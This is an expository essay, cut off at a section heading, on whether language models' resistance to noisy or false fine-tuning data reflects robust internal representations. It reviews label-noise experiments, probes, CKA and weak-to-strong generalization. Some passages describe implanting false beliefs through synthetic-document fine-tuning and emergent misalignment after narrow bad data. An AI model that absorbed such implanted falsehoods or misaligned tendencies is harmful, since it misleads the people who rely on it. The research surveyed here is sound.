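# Does Resistance to Bad Fine-Tuning Data Show That a Model's Internal Representations Are Robust?

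## The question and the concepts it needs

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, usually to fit the model to one task, such as sorting customer reviews. The smaller dataset often contains mistakes because annotators make errors, scraped text is wrong, or sometimes someone adds a falsehood deliberately. Bad data means fine-tuning data whose answers are wrong or harmful, whether through random errors or a consistent falsehood. Some models still answer correctly after training on bad data. Researchers disagree about what causes this resistance, and in particular about whether it shows that the model's internal representations of the world, or of its task, are robust.

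*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports an experiment that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, on 10,000 Yelp reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", with 40% of the labels flipped. The model scored 85.1% on 1,000 correctly labeled test reviews, nine points below the 94.1% scored by a copy trained on clean labels. Three more runs with the same share of flipped labels but different random seeds, which set such things as the order of the examples, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. All four runs started from the same pretrained model, so what it already encoded about sentiment, which might seem to explain the first run's resistance to wrong labels, cannot by itself explain a spread of nearly 70 points.

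After fine-tuning on bad data, a model may score well because it kept its original encoding of the task, or because it learned a different encoding that works about as well. A good score alone doesn't show which of these happened.

### What fine-tuning does to a model

A language model is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training a loss function scores each answer, and the usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for a review of a terrible meal. If the label is "negative", the loss is 0.11. If somebody has flipped the label to "positive", the loss is 2.30, and the correction is correspondingly large. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

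θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ; B)

Here θ stands for the weights, B for a small batch of examples, ∇L for the gradient (how fast the loss changes as each weight changes) and η for the learning rate, which scales the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 moves to 0.48 at a learning rate of 0.01, but only to 0.4998 at 0.0001. The Llama-2 run used a refinement of this rule with a learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 16, so three passes through the data took 1,875 steps. An average batch held six or seven flipped labels and nine or ten correct ones, and each step was based on their combined gradient.

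The experimenters used a form of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. At the setting they chose for this task, LoRA adds the product of a 4,096-by-32 matrix and a 32-by-4,096 matrix, and trains only the 262,144 numbers in those two matrices. The model's internal representations can still change, because the added product feeds into everything the model computes afterwards.

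### Activations, probes and CKA

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, each of which computes 4,096 activations per token. A representation is the pattern of activations a model uses to encode something, such as a city's location or whether a statement is true.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read such a property from the activations. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained one on 800 true and 800 false statements. They could then give the model a new sentence, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and check whether its activations fell on the true or false side of the probe's dividing line. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information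 in a simple form, but not that the model uses it.

To compare two models, researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly the two arrange the same inputs in activation space. They run the same inputs through both models and stack the activations from one layer into matrices H and H̃, one row per input, with the average subtracted:

CKA = ‖H̃ᵀH‖² / (‖HᵀH‖ · ‖H̃ᵀH̃‖)

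The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA stays at 1 if fine-tuning only rotates all the activations together, but it falls if fine-tuning mixes the activations for reviews of bad restaurants with those for reviews of good ones. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports CKA as low as 0.89 between models trained on clean labels with different seeds, so a value of 0.87 after training on bad data would be little evidence that the bad data caused the difference.

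### World models and task representations

A world model is a network's internal encoding of the state of some domain, on which the network's answers to many different questions depend. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a testable definition, under which a network contains a world model if some simple function, typically linear, maps its activations to a simplified description of the world that produced the input. The paper calls the world model causal if it also determines some aspect of the output.

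In the best-known early example, from 2022, Kenneth Li and others studied a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. They found a fairly concise mapping from its activations to the state of the board. Later work on the same network found brittle rules of thumb operating alongside this representation of the board. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models encode geography in linear form. Li and colleagues are cautious about that result because statistics of which words occur together already contain a rough map.

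In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small networks on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities instead of ordinary text. Each city appeared only as a code number. For example, the distance between city 0865 and city 4879 is 769. Park never gave the networks the cities' coordinates, but for most of the tasks a linear probe could recover them from the activations.

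A task representation is the internal encoding of which task the model is performing and how its inputs map to outputs. In the Yelp case, Llama-2 scored 1.1% on the test before fine-tuning, far below chance, most likely because it did not reply with either of the expected words. Much of what it learned from fine-tuning was therefore probably the task itself, which was to answer with one word that matched the kind of review. Flipped labels corrupt that mapping without necessarily disturbing what the model encodes about restaurants, so task representations need a separate name.

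### Three measures of resistance

Resistance is how little a model's behaviour changes when it is fine-tuned on bad data. Researchers measure it in at least three ways.

One measure of resistance is the accuracy a model loses at a given share of wrong data. It suits experiments with label noise, in which the experimenter replaces target answers with wrong ones at a known rate, as in the Yelp case. It also applies to other kinds of error. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), the small model Gemma-2B tolerated training sets in which 25% of the worked solutions contained flawed reasoning, and its accuracy declined steadily above that share.

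Another is the share at which accuracy collapses. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% of the answers correct. They put the threshold for reliable performance at 50% correct. Their paper is less steady on small doses: the abstract reports that 10–25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance, while the results section calls the effect of the same amount insignificant. Part of the trouble may be the baseline. Their "100% correct" point is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so the comparison mixes the harm from wrong answers with whatever fine-tuning does by itself. (Two of the three authors work for a company, Invisible Technologies, that sells training data.)

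The last measure is the number of steps a model needs to learn the falsehood. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses survival analysis, a statistical method for studying waiting times, to model when each fact is learned during fine-tuning. The same method would work for false facts. But Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that step counts change with the learning rate, and even with a rescaling of the weights that leaves every output the same.

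The measures need not agree. A model might lose almost nothing at 40% wrong data and fall apart at 45%.

### Four senses of representational robustness

Representational robustness is an internal property of a model. It is the degree to which a representation stays intact, in use and shared across tasks under training or perturbation. A representation can have one of these properties without the others.

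The weakest claim of survival is that the representation can still be decoded after training. Testing it requires choosing whether to reuse the old probe or train a new one. Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad data from one narrow area. In Llama 3.3 70B, it rotated the direction that separates true from false, leaving a cosine of only about 0.58 between the old and new directions, where 1 means no rotation. They therefore trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. Some claims of survival lack even this evidence. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) interprets forgetting after fine-tuning as lost access rather than erasure, but acknowledges that it did not show that the forgotten facts could be recovered.

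A stronger requirement is that the model still uses the representation. The standard test is to alter the representation and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues recount a 2017 study in which Alec Radford and others found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of product reviews. When they held it at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. If the same intervention did nothing after fine-tuning, sentiment might still be readable from the neuron, but the network would no longer be using the neuron to produce its text.

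A representation may also be shared across tasks. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, contrast unified representations with fractured ones. In a fractured network, one mechanism might do the arithmetic for calculus and another the arithmetic for physics, so improving the first would not improve the second.

Finally, a representation may be stable under small weight changes. This sense of robustness is the closest to fine-tuning, which consists of many small weight changes. Kumar and colleagues compared networks that draw the same image of a skull, some produced by an open-ended evolutionary search and others by ordinary gradient descent. Their outputs were identical, but their internal representations were very different. Varying individual weights was a far better way to vary the image's underlying concepts in the evolved networks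 than in the others. Stability here means that small weight changes can alter the output but preserve the regularities of the subject. A network of this kind should be easier to teach, presumably whether it is taught a truth or a coherent falsehood.

### Why resistance cannot be the measure of robustness

If we called a representation robust whenever its model resists bad data, the claim that robust representations cause resistance would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. This definition would also mean that the 95.7% run had a robust representation and the 27.2% run did not, even though both runs started from the same representation.

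Behaviour is also weak evidence about a model's internal representations. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that saying it had a model of the game would add nothing. To test whether resistance to bad data shows robust representations, a researcher has to measure the representations by some other means, preferably before fine-tuning, and then check whether that measurement predicts resistance.

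Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that ordinary probes cannot show which of several readable encodings a model is using. They instead examine how a model generalises after training on small new datasets. One network predicted planetary orbits very well, but when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. Their method uses the response to new training data to infer the world model, but resistance is also a response to new training data. The two differ because the new data in their method agree with the true world, while bad data do not. Still, a correlation between their method's results and resistance would be weaker evidence than a correlation between resistance and something read directly from the activations.

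### Four possible outcomes

Behaviour and representation are measured separately, and each can hold or change, so there are four possible outcomes. Synthetic document fine-tuning can change both. It implants a claim by training a model on many generated documents written as if the claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 such documents per claim. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For all but the most absurd claims, the trained models generally relied on the falsehood in related tasks, and standard truth probes tended to classify it as true. *Layer of Truth* (2025) also reports lasting drift in internal representations after repeated exposure to confidently stated false claims.

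| Behaviour | Representation | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Held | Typing errors in 40% of the reviews left Llama-2 at 94.1% and disturbed activations less than flipped labels did (*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*). |
| Held | Changed | With 40% of labels flipped, the small model Qwen2 classified many reviews as before, but CKA for those reviews fell to 0.61 in the last layer (*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*). |
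| Changed | Held | Llama 3.3 70B learned to answer as historical figures, but its truth score for their outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05 (Sturgeon and colleagues). |
| Changed | Changed | Emergent misalignment in the same model raised the truth score of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28 (Sturgeon and colleagues). |

The top row is an imperfect example because the typing errors are in the questions, while the answers are still correct. "Held" and "changed" are also matters of degree. On the truth scale in the last two rows, 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one, so even the larger shift covers little more than a quarter of the distance between them. The answer also depends on which representation one examines. In a LessWrong post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, the control beliefs of Llama-3 8B stayed largely stable compared with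 the other categories.

### Four views

Writers explain resistance, or its absence, in four ways.

- Resistance shows well-formed representations: a model that encodes a domain accurately and coherently has many answers resting on that encoding, and scattered wrong examples cannot easily shift it.
- Resistance comes from the data and the optimiser: random errors largely cancel, the correct majority sets the direction of the updates, and a low learning rate or a short run limits the damage, whatever the model encodes.
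- Shared representations spread bad data further: when many behaviours depend on one encoding, a change to it reaches all of them, which may be why fine-tuning on false facts could induce broader misalignment in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026).
- Fine-tuning changes outputs and leaves knowledge in place: it adds what Park, describing earlier work, calls "thin wrappers" around pretrained representations, so a model can start giving wrong answers while its internal encoding of the facts stays much as it was.

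## What happens inside models fine-tuned on wrong answers

All four views have to explain the same measurements. The fullest set comes from *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, which tracked the answers and activations of three models: Llama-2-7B, GPT-2 (124 million parameters, from 2019) and Qwen2-0.5B (half a billion parameters). All three are small or old by the standards of 2026.

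The researchers fine-tuned each model on three tasks: labeling Yelp reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. In each run they corrupted 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples in one of three ways. Typing errors garbled about a tenth of the words in the input. Grammatical errors swapped words such as "is" and "are". Label noise flipped a review's label to the only other option, replaced the answer to a question with one drawn at random from the training set, or paired an English sentence with an unrelated French one. For example, "Swimming at night is dangerous" was paired with the French for "It's strawberry season."

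### How much the models lost

Typing and grammatical errors mostly had little effect on scores and sometimes raised them slightly, but label noise lowered them. The table gives scores on clean test data: accuracy for sentiment, F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) for questions, and BLEU (overlap of word sequences with a reference translation) for translation.

| Task | Model | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
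|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
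| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Llama-2 labeled reviews more accurately after training with 30% of the labels flipped than after training on clean ones. On questions, it scored 52.2 at 30% noise and 73.9 at 40%. These improvements are probably due to chance rather than the extra wrong answers, since each cell in the table is a single run and Llama-2's sentiment accuracy varied widely between seeds at 40% noise. Even a 20-point gap between two Llama-2 cells may not reflect a real difference.

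According to the study's appendix, GPT-2's 75.5% comes from flipping the labels of examples chosen for their influence on the model. When the experimenters flipped labels at random, GPT-2 scored 82.3%. If they also chose the other two models' flips by influence, the sentiment rows overstate the harm that ordinary annotation mistakes would do. Using LoRA instead of training all the weights made little difference to GPT-2's score (73.9% versus 75.5%).

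Translation quality barely fell in the two larger models, even when 40% of the French sentences were unrelated to the English. Unrelated sentences are wrong translations, but they don't form a consistent alternative to the right one.

### Where the activations changed

The experimenters compared the attention weights of each noise-trained model, layer by layer, with those of a copy fine-tuned on clean data. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the other tokens in the text. These weights changed little, and the ranking of the most heavily weighted tokens stayed mostly the same. The small changes were in the early layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2 and in the early to middle layers of Llama-2.

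By contrast, the CKA similarity between the noisy and clean models' activations was generally high in the early layers and fell in the later ones, except for translation in Qwen2. Information about the task also becomes readable in the later layers. The experimenters established this with linear probes for sentiment and with the logit lens for questions and translation. The logit lens feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the model's output step to find the word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

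Since attention held steady, the study concludes by elimination that noise mainly reshapes the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately between attention steps. The changes appear in late layers, but that doesn't settle which of the four views is right either. Flipped labels might alter only how the model turns an intact encoding of sentiment into a word, or they might damage the encoding itself, which may form in those same layers.

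Under label noise, CKA with a clean fine-tuned copy fell to between 0.11 and 0.42, compared with at least 0.89 between clean runs. That drop seems too large to come from differences between seeds, but the 0.89 floor describes clean training, where seeds hardly matter (Llama-2's clean accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 94.5%). Under 40% noise the seeds produced very different models, and two noisy runs might differ from each other as much as either differs from a clean one. The comparison also doesn't measure how far the noisy or clean model moved from the pretrained one, so a low CKA shows that their representations differ, but not that noise destroyed something pretraining had built.

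### Unchanged answers with shifted activations

The result most relevant to robustness comes from comparing test items on which the noisy and clean models made the same prediction with items on which their predictions differed. Activations shifted in both groups, but usually more when the predictions differed. For Qwen2 on sentiment at 40% noise, CKA in the last layer was 0.26 for items with different predictions and 0.61 for items with the same prediction. Llama-2 on questions showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

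This is a real problem for inferring an intact representation from a good score, but it is weaker evidence that the representation was damaged.

The Qwen2 case is a poor example of resistance. The two models had accuracies of 94.4% and 57.7%, so their predictions can have matched on at most about 63% of the reviews. Since random guessing would have produced matches on about half, many of the "unchanged" predictions were probably coincidences.

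Even a model that truly resists wrong labels should have somewhat different activations after training on them. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the loss is lowest when the model gives the right label a probability of 0.6 instead of nearly 1. That model would still label every review correctly, but its last-layer activations would have to differ from the clean model's because the probabilities are computed from them. CKA can detect shrinking along the one direction that separates good reviews from bad, but not a uniform shrinking of all the activations. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports this loss of confidence in a 395-million-parameter model that sorts messages into named categories. The model was overconfident after clean training, but its average confidence was below its accuracy after every noisy run.

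The study also lacks a causal test. Nobody altered the shifted activations to see whether the answers depended on them, and a shift with no effect on the output would also lower CKA. The logit lens result is not a functional test, because it comes from the last layer, where the logit lens is simply the model's output. For Llama-2 on questions at 40% noise, the lens ranked the right first token much higher on items with unchanged predictions than on the rest (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.74 against 0.37, where 1 means always first).

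### Correct rules behind wrong answers

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) ran the missing kind of test on small transformers trained from scratch. One network learned to add four-digit numbers from training problems, 5% of which had random wrong sums. At first it gave the right answers even to the corrupted problems, and then it memorised the wrong ones. By the end of training, it was nearly perfect both at reproducing the wrong sums and at solving new problems.

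The fine-tuned models still represented the right answers internally. Partway through the network, the logit lens showed the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted problems and the memorised wrong digit for about a tenth. At the last layer, these figures were roughly 0% and 100%.

A second network answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", for which it had to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. It didn't need to identify Drew to give a wrong name it had memorised for such a question. Yet when Du and colleagues erased the information about Drew from its activations, it became worse at producing the memorised wrong name too, because memorisation had built on the correct computation.

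In the addition network, they also found that the most influential neuron's activation for the false sum 3536 + 4028 = 6108 fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its general pattern across other sums stayed much the same. Restoring the earlier activations largely removed the memorised errors and hardly affected new sums. Here resistance coincided with a representation that was intact and in use. But the noise rate was low, and the network had learned its rule from the same noisy data, so the experiment doesn't show what fine-tuning does to a representation formed beforehand.

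At much higher noise, a network can still contain the correct rule even when its outputs don't resist the wrong answers. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7, with up to 80% of the training answers replaced by random ones. Each neuron's weights, plotted across the numbers 0 to 112, form a rough wave, and Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. After training with 80% noise, the unfiltered network's answers were badly corrupted, but the filtered network solved new sums almost perfectly. The frequencies they removed held most of the memorised errors.

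So a network can fail the behavioural test and still contain the right rule in nearly usable form. The filter worked because mathematicians already knew what a solution to modular addition looks like, and nobody has comparable knowledge for sentiment or history. A more general method, which sorted whole neurons into rule-following and memorising ones, recovered much less.

### Random errors and consistent ones

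Everything so far concerns errors that are random or nearly so. Models respond differently when the wrong answers follow a pattern.

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, fine-tuned 23 models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters on about 11,000 instructions, with 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the answers corrupted. In one condition, the wrong answers were irrelevant because they were taken from other questions. In another, they were counterfactual, meaning that they kept the requested format but contradicted the correct answer. For example, a counterfactual answer to a request for the three largest countries lists Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino.

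With irrelevant answers, the models' outputs stayed close in meaning to the reference answers through 75% contamination, at 75–85% similarity, and then collapsed to 3–15% at 100%. This sounds like remarkable resistance, but the similarity score mostly reflects whether an answer is on topic. Accuracy fell steadily, from about 80% to zero. With counterfactual answers there was no collapse in similarity at all. It stayed at 75–80% even when every training answer was wrong, while accuracy was only about 25%. The same similarity score can therefore go with a model that mostly ignores the bad data or with one that has mostly adopted it. (The baselines were also models with no fine-tuning, the same weakness as in Ouyang and colleagues' GPT-4o experiment, and the study did not examine activations.)

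The models picked up the counterfactual pattern sooner than the irrelevant one, many of them at 25% contamination. They picked up backwards spelling even sooner, and with a quarter of the training answers reversed, nearly all of their outputs followed that pattern. This shows that a majority of clean examples does not always protect a model, although backwards spelling isn't a falsehood.

Khan and Misri compared random and consistent errors at the same rate. Their model scored 86.9% after training on 2,818 clean examples. Random wrong labels lowered the score by 0.2 points at a rate of 10% (too little to detect), 3.4 points at 20% and 8.7 points at 40%. They then replaced each wrong label with the option that models trained on clean data tended to confuse with the right one, so that the errors within each category were consistent. At 20%, these errors lowered the score by 7.4 points, nearly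 as much as random errors did at 40%.

Each noisy condition was run only once. Four clean runs differed by about a tenth of a point, so chance probably doesn't explain a four-point gap, unless noise increases the differences between seeds, as it did for Llama-2. The consistent errors were also the most plausible ones, so either property could have caused the harm. A run that gave each category a fixed but implausible wrong label would show which one did.

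In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) removed more of the confounds, but he trained models from scratch instead of fine-tuning them. Each mathematical problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. He measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. An 86-million-parameter model scored 59% when the errors were random and 49% when they all followed one false rule.

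The more common test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. On that test, the same model gave the correct solution a higher probability than the random error in 87% of cases. Much of this apparent preference arises because scattered wrong answers each get little probability, so the correct answer is more likely than any one of them even in a model that doesn't favor correct answers overall. The same effect accounts for some of the resistance to random errors in any study that scores only a model's top answer, including the question-answering experiments above.

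However, one consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, did lose to the truth, by 56% to 44%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result. Measuring accuracy on the trained task can also fail to reveal some effects of consistent errors, such as emergent misalignment.

### Larger models

Most results on larger models come from mathematical reasoning, where the models appear resistant to training on wrong answers. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long worked solutions. The model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.7 to 66.3 when the solutions were correct, and to 63.1 when they all ended in wrong answers. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model scored 53.5 after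 training only on correct solutions and 50.3 after training only on incorrect ones.

A solution with a wrong final answer may be mostly right. *Shape of Thought* examined ten such solutions from one model and found only minor problems in six. It also tested model-written solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and these did much more harm. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% without fine-tuning, 23% after training on solutions with correct answers, 14% when half of the solutions were thoroughly flawed, and 8% when all of them were.

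The 32-billion-parameter model's performance also collapsed when enough of its training data was corrupted. It still averaged 62.0 with 70% of the digits in its training solutions replaced at random, but only 2.7 with all of them replaced, far below its average before fine-tuning. It may have lost the ability to do arithmetic, or it may have learned to write random digits. The experimenters measured only its scores, which would be the same in either case. Shuffling all the reasoning steps without changing their content eliminated the gain from training (56.1). The training seems to have taught the model how to lay out long arguments, and the wrong answers did not interfere much with learning this.

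It is less clear whether resistance grows with model size. The three models in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* come from different families, and the middle-sized one did worst on sentiment. *Shape of Thought* compares two models from the same family. Training on wrong-answer solutions instead of correct ones lowered Gemma-2's score by four points at 2 billion parameters and two points at 9 billion, a difference of ten problems on a 500-problem test.

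In the controlled studies, larger models handled random errors better. Liu and Lu found that bigger networks generalised better from noisy sums once they were large enough to memorise the noise, provided the training settings suited them. In Krestnikov's experiments, the share of probability on the correct solution rose from 19% at 3.5 million parameters to 59% at 86 million. Part of that rise is an artefact, because the smallest models spread probability over wrong answers that never occurred in training.

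Size gave no such protection against consistent errors. Krestnikov's models showed no preference for the truth over the main false rules at any size. In his models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the correct share fell from about 55% to 43% when the wrong answers in the training text followed a pattern the model could learn. Scaria and colleagues found that larger models within a family adopted counterfactual answers more readily than smaller ones. Phi-4 Mini lost the most accuracy, though it also had the most to lose because it was the most accurate model before training. They call this a "capability curse", meaning that a model that is better at working out what its training examples have in common will also be better at learning an error they share.

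## The view that resistance shows well-formed representations

The argument for this view is that if a model already encodes the right concept strongly, one small change to its weights can fit all the correct answers in the fine-tuning data. Scattered errors have nothing in common, so each needs its own change. Gradient descent is quickest to make changes that lower the loss on many examples at once, so the model learns the correct answers first and the errors later, if training lasts long enough.

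### The argument in numbers

A simplified version of the Yelp experiment shows the sizes involved. Suppose the representations stay fixed and fine-tuning trains only a linear readout, which starts at zero. Each review's activations contain a sentiment feature of strength a, positive for good reviews and negative for bad ones, and a feature of strength 1 that belongs to that review alone. The targets are +1 and −1, there are n reviews, and a share p of them have flipped labels. The first step of gradient descent on the squared error then moves the output for each training review in two ways, both scaled by the learning rate:

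- toward the true sentiment, by (1 − 2p)a²
- toward the review's own label, right or wrong, by 1/n

With 10,000 reviews, 40% of the labels flipped, and a = 1, these amounts are 0.2 and 0.0001, so the pull toward the truth is 2,000 times as strong. A weight of 1 on the sentiment feature would fit all 6,000 correct labels. Fitting the 4,000 flipped labels too would take a total weight change roughly a hundred times as large. But if the model encodes sentiment at a strength of only 0.01, the pull toward the truth falls to 0.00002, and memorising individual labels becomes faster.

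The result depends heavily on both the strength of the encoding and p, a property of the data. The calculation also assumes that the errors are unrelated to anything the model encodes. If the wrong labels followed another strongly encoded feature, such as review length, then by the same arithmetic the model would tend to learn the mistakes.

Few researchers assert the view in full. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) come closest in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, where they argue that strong pretrained models should already have good representations of the tasks people care about, so a weak supervisor only has to elicit what the model knows. They offer good representations as a reason to hope for resistance, but they don't infer good representations from resistance, as the view does.

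### Strong students and weak teachers

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used its predictions on new examples to fine-tune a much larger one. The small model is the teacher and the large one the student. They also fine-tuned a copy of the student on correct labels to find its ceiling, and then calculated the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

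gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of it. Training on a weak teacher's labels is a harder test than training on random label noise, because the teacher's mistakes depend on the example and may follow a pattern.

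The experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. In reward modelling (predicting which chatbot replies people prefer), students usually recovered about 10%.

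Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. If larger models have better representations, and better representations make models more resistant, larger students should have recovered more on chess too. Someone could answer that models encode chess and human preferences less strongly than ordinary language tasks, but that answer is circular unless the strength of encoding is measured separately.

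In many cases, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of their mistakes. But it fits the view well that larger students agreed with their teachers' wrong answers less than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit those errors.

The length of training also mattered. When the student was much larger than the teacher, accuracy on the reward task often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, though finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited data would imitate its teacher perfectly. If so, even a model with excellent representations would eventually learn its teacher's errors.

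### Salience

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student model can outperform its teacher when the right concept is "salient" inside the student. They tested this idea in several ways, but they list a good definition of salience as an open question.

One method added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The added term did not use the correct labels, so the student must have had much of the needed knowledge already.

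For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, to make the subject more salient. This raised the recovered share of the gap by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of the replies in that text came from people or stronger models, so the extra training may also have taught the student something new about good replies.

The most direct test used linear probes on the student's final activations. A probe trained on correct labels scored 72% on average before any fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning on correct labels scored 82%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's faulty labels and then training a probe on correct ones gave 78%, so training on faulty labels made the true answers easier to read from the activations. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than a student simply fine-tuned on the faulty labels, so the activations contained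 information that the student's answers didn't reflect. The probe doesn't show that the student used this information, but the result is good evidence that a representation can survive bad data, and even improve.

Burns and colleagues also suggest that the errors in their students' training labels may have been easy to resist, because nothing in pretraining particularly encouraged the students to encode the mistakes of small language models. Models trained on human text probably do encode people's mistakes, and may imitate them much more readily. This is the case in the calculation above where the errors follow a strong feature.

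### Predicting resistance from representations

If the view is right, a measurement of a model's representations should predict how well it will resist bad fine-tuning data. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) offers such a measurement. Its theory treats fine-tuning as learning a linear function on fixed representations, as in the Yelp calculation, and compares the main directions of variation in the teacher's activations with those in the student's. The teacher's errors do lasting damage where the student's main directions cover something that the teacher's do not. Errors that don't align with the student's main directions don't spread to new examples, even if the student memorised them in training.

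Researchers can estimate the size of this overlap without knowing any correct answers. Xue and colleagues tested 150 small transformers and 52 large language models across eight datasets and found evidence that supports this view: the estimate correlated strongly with how well students did after training on their teachers' labels.

However, the theory supports a more qualified claim than "better representations resist more", because the overlap depends on the teacher as well as the student. With the same teacher, a student whose main directions cover more can have a larger overlap, and so fall further short of its own ceiling, even if it performs better than a poorer student. The theory also treats the representations as fixed, so it addresses which representations help a model resist, but not whether fine-tuning damages them.

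Other theoretical work gives representations a similar role. In the model analysed in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student can beat its teacher only if its pretrained features suit the task well enough. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) studies linear regression and finds that a student can filter out its teacher's scattered noise but is still limited by what the teacher is structurally unable to represent.

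But a student can beat its teacher without having better representations. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that this can happen in linear regression even when the two have the same features and training rule, if the number of examples the teacher labels falls in a middle range. With fewer examples the student gets too little signal, and with more it inherits the teacher's noise. The student's success can therefore come entirely from the amount of data, and someone who saw only its score might wrongly credit its representations.

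Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviour and activations in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, and their results also complicate the view. They started removing or rewriting harmful text at the beginning of pretraining, or 20% or 60% of the way through. Starting earlier made it easier for linear probes to separate safe from harmful examples. But with ordinary text generation, the models that behaved most safely after later, harmless fine-tuning were often those with interventions starting at 20% or 60%, even though their representations separated the examples less cleanly.

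### Equal scores, unequal retention

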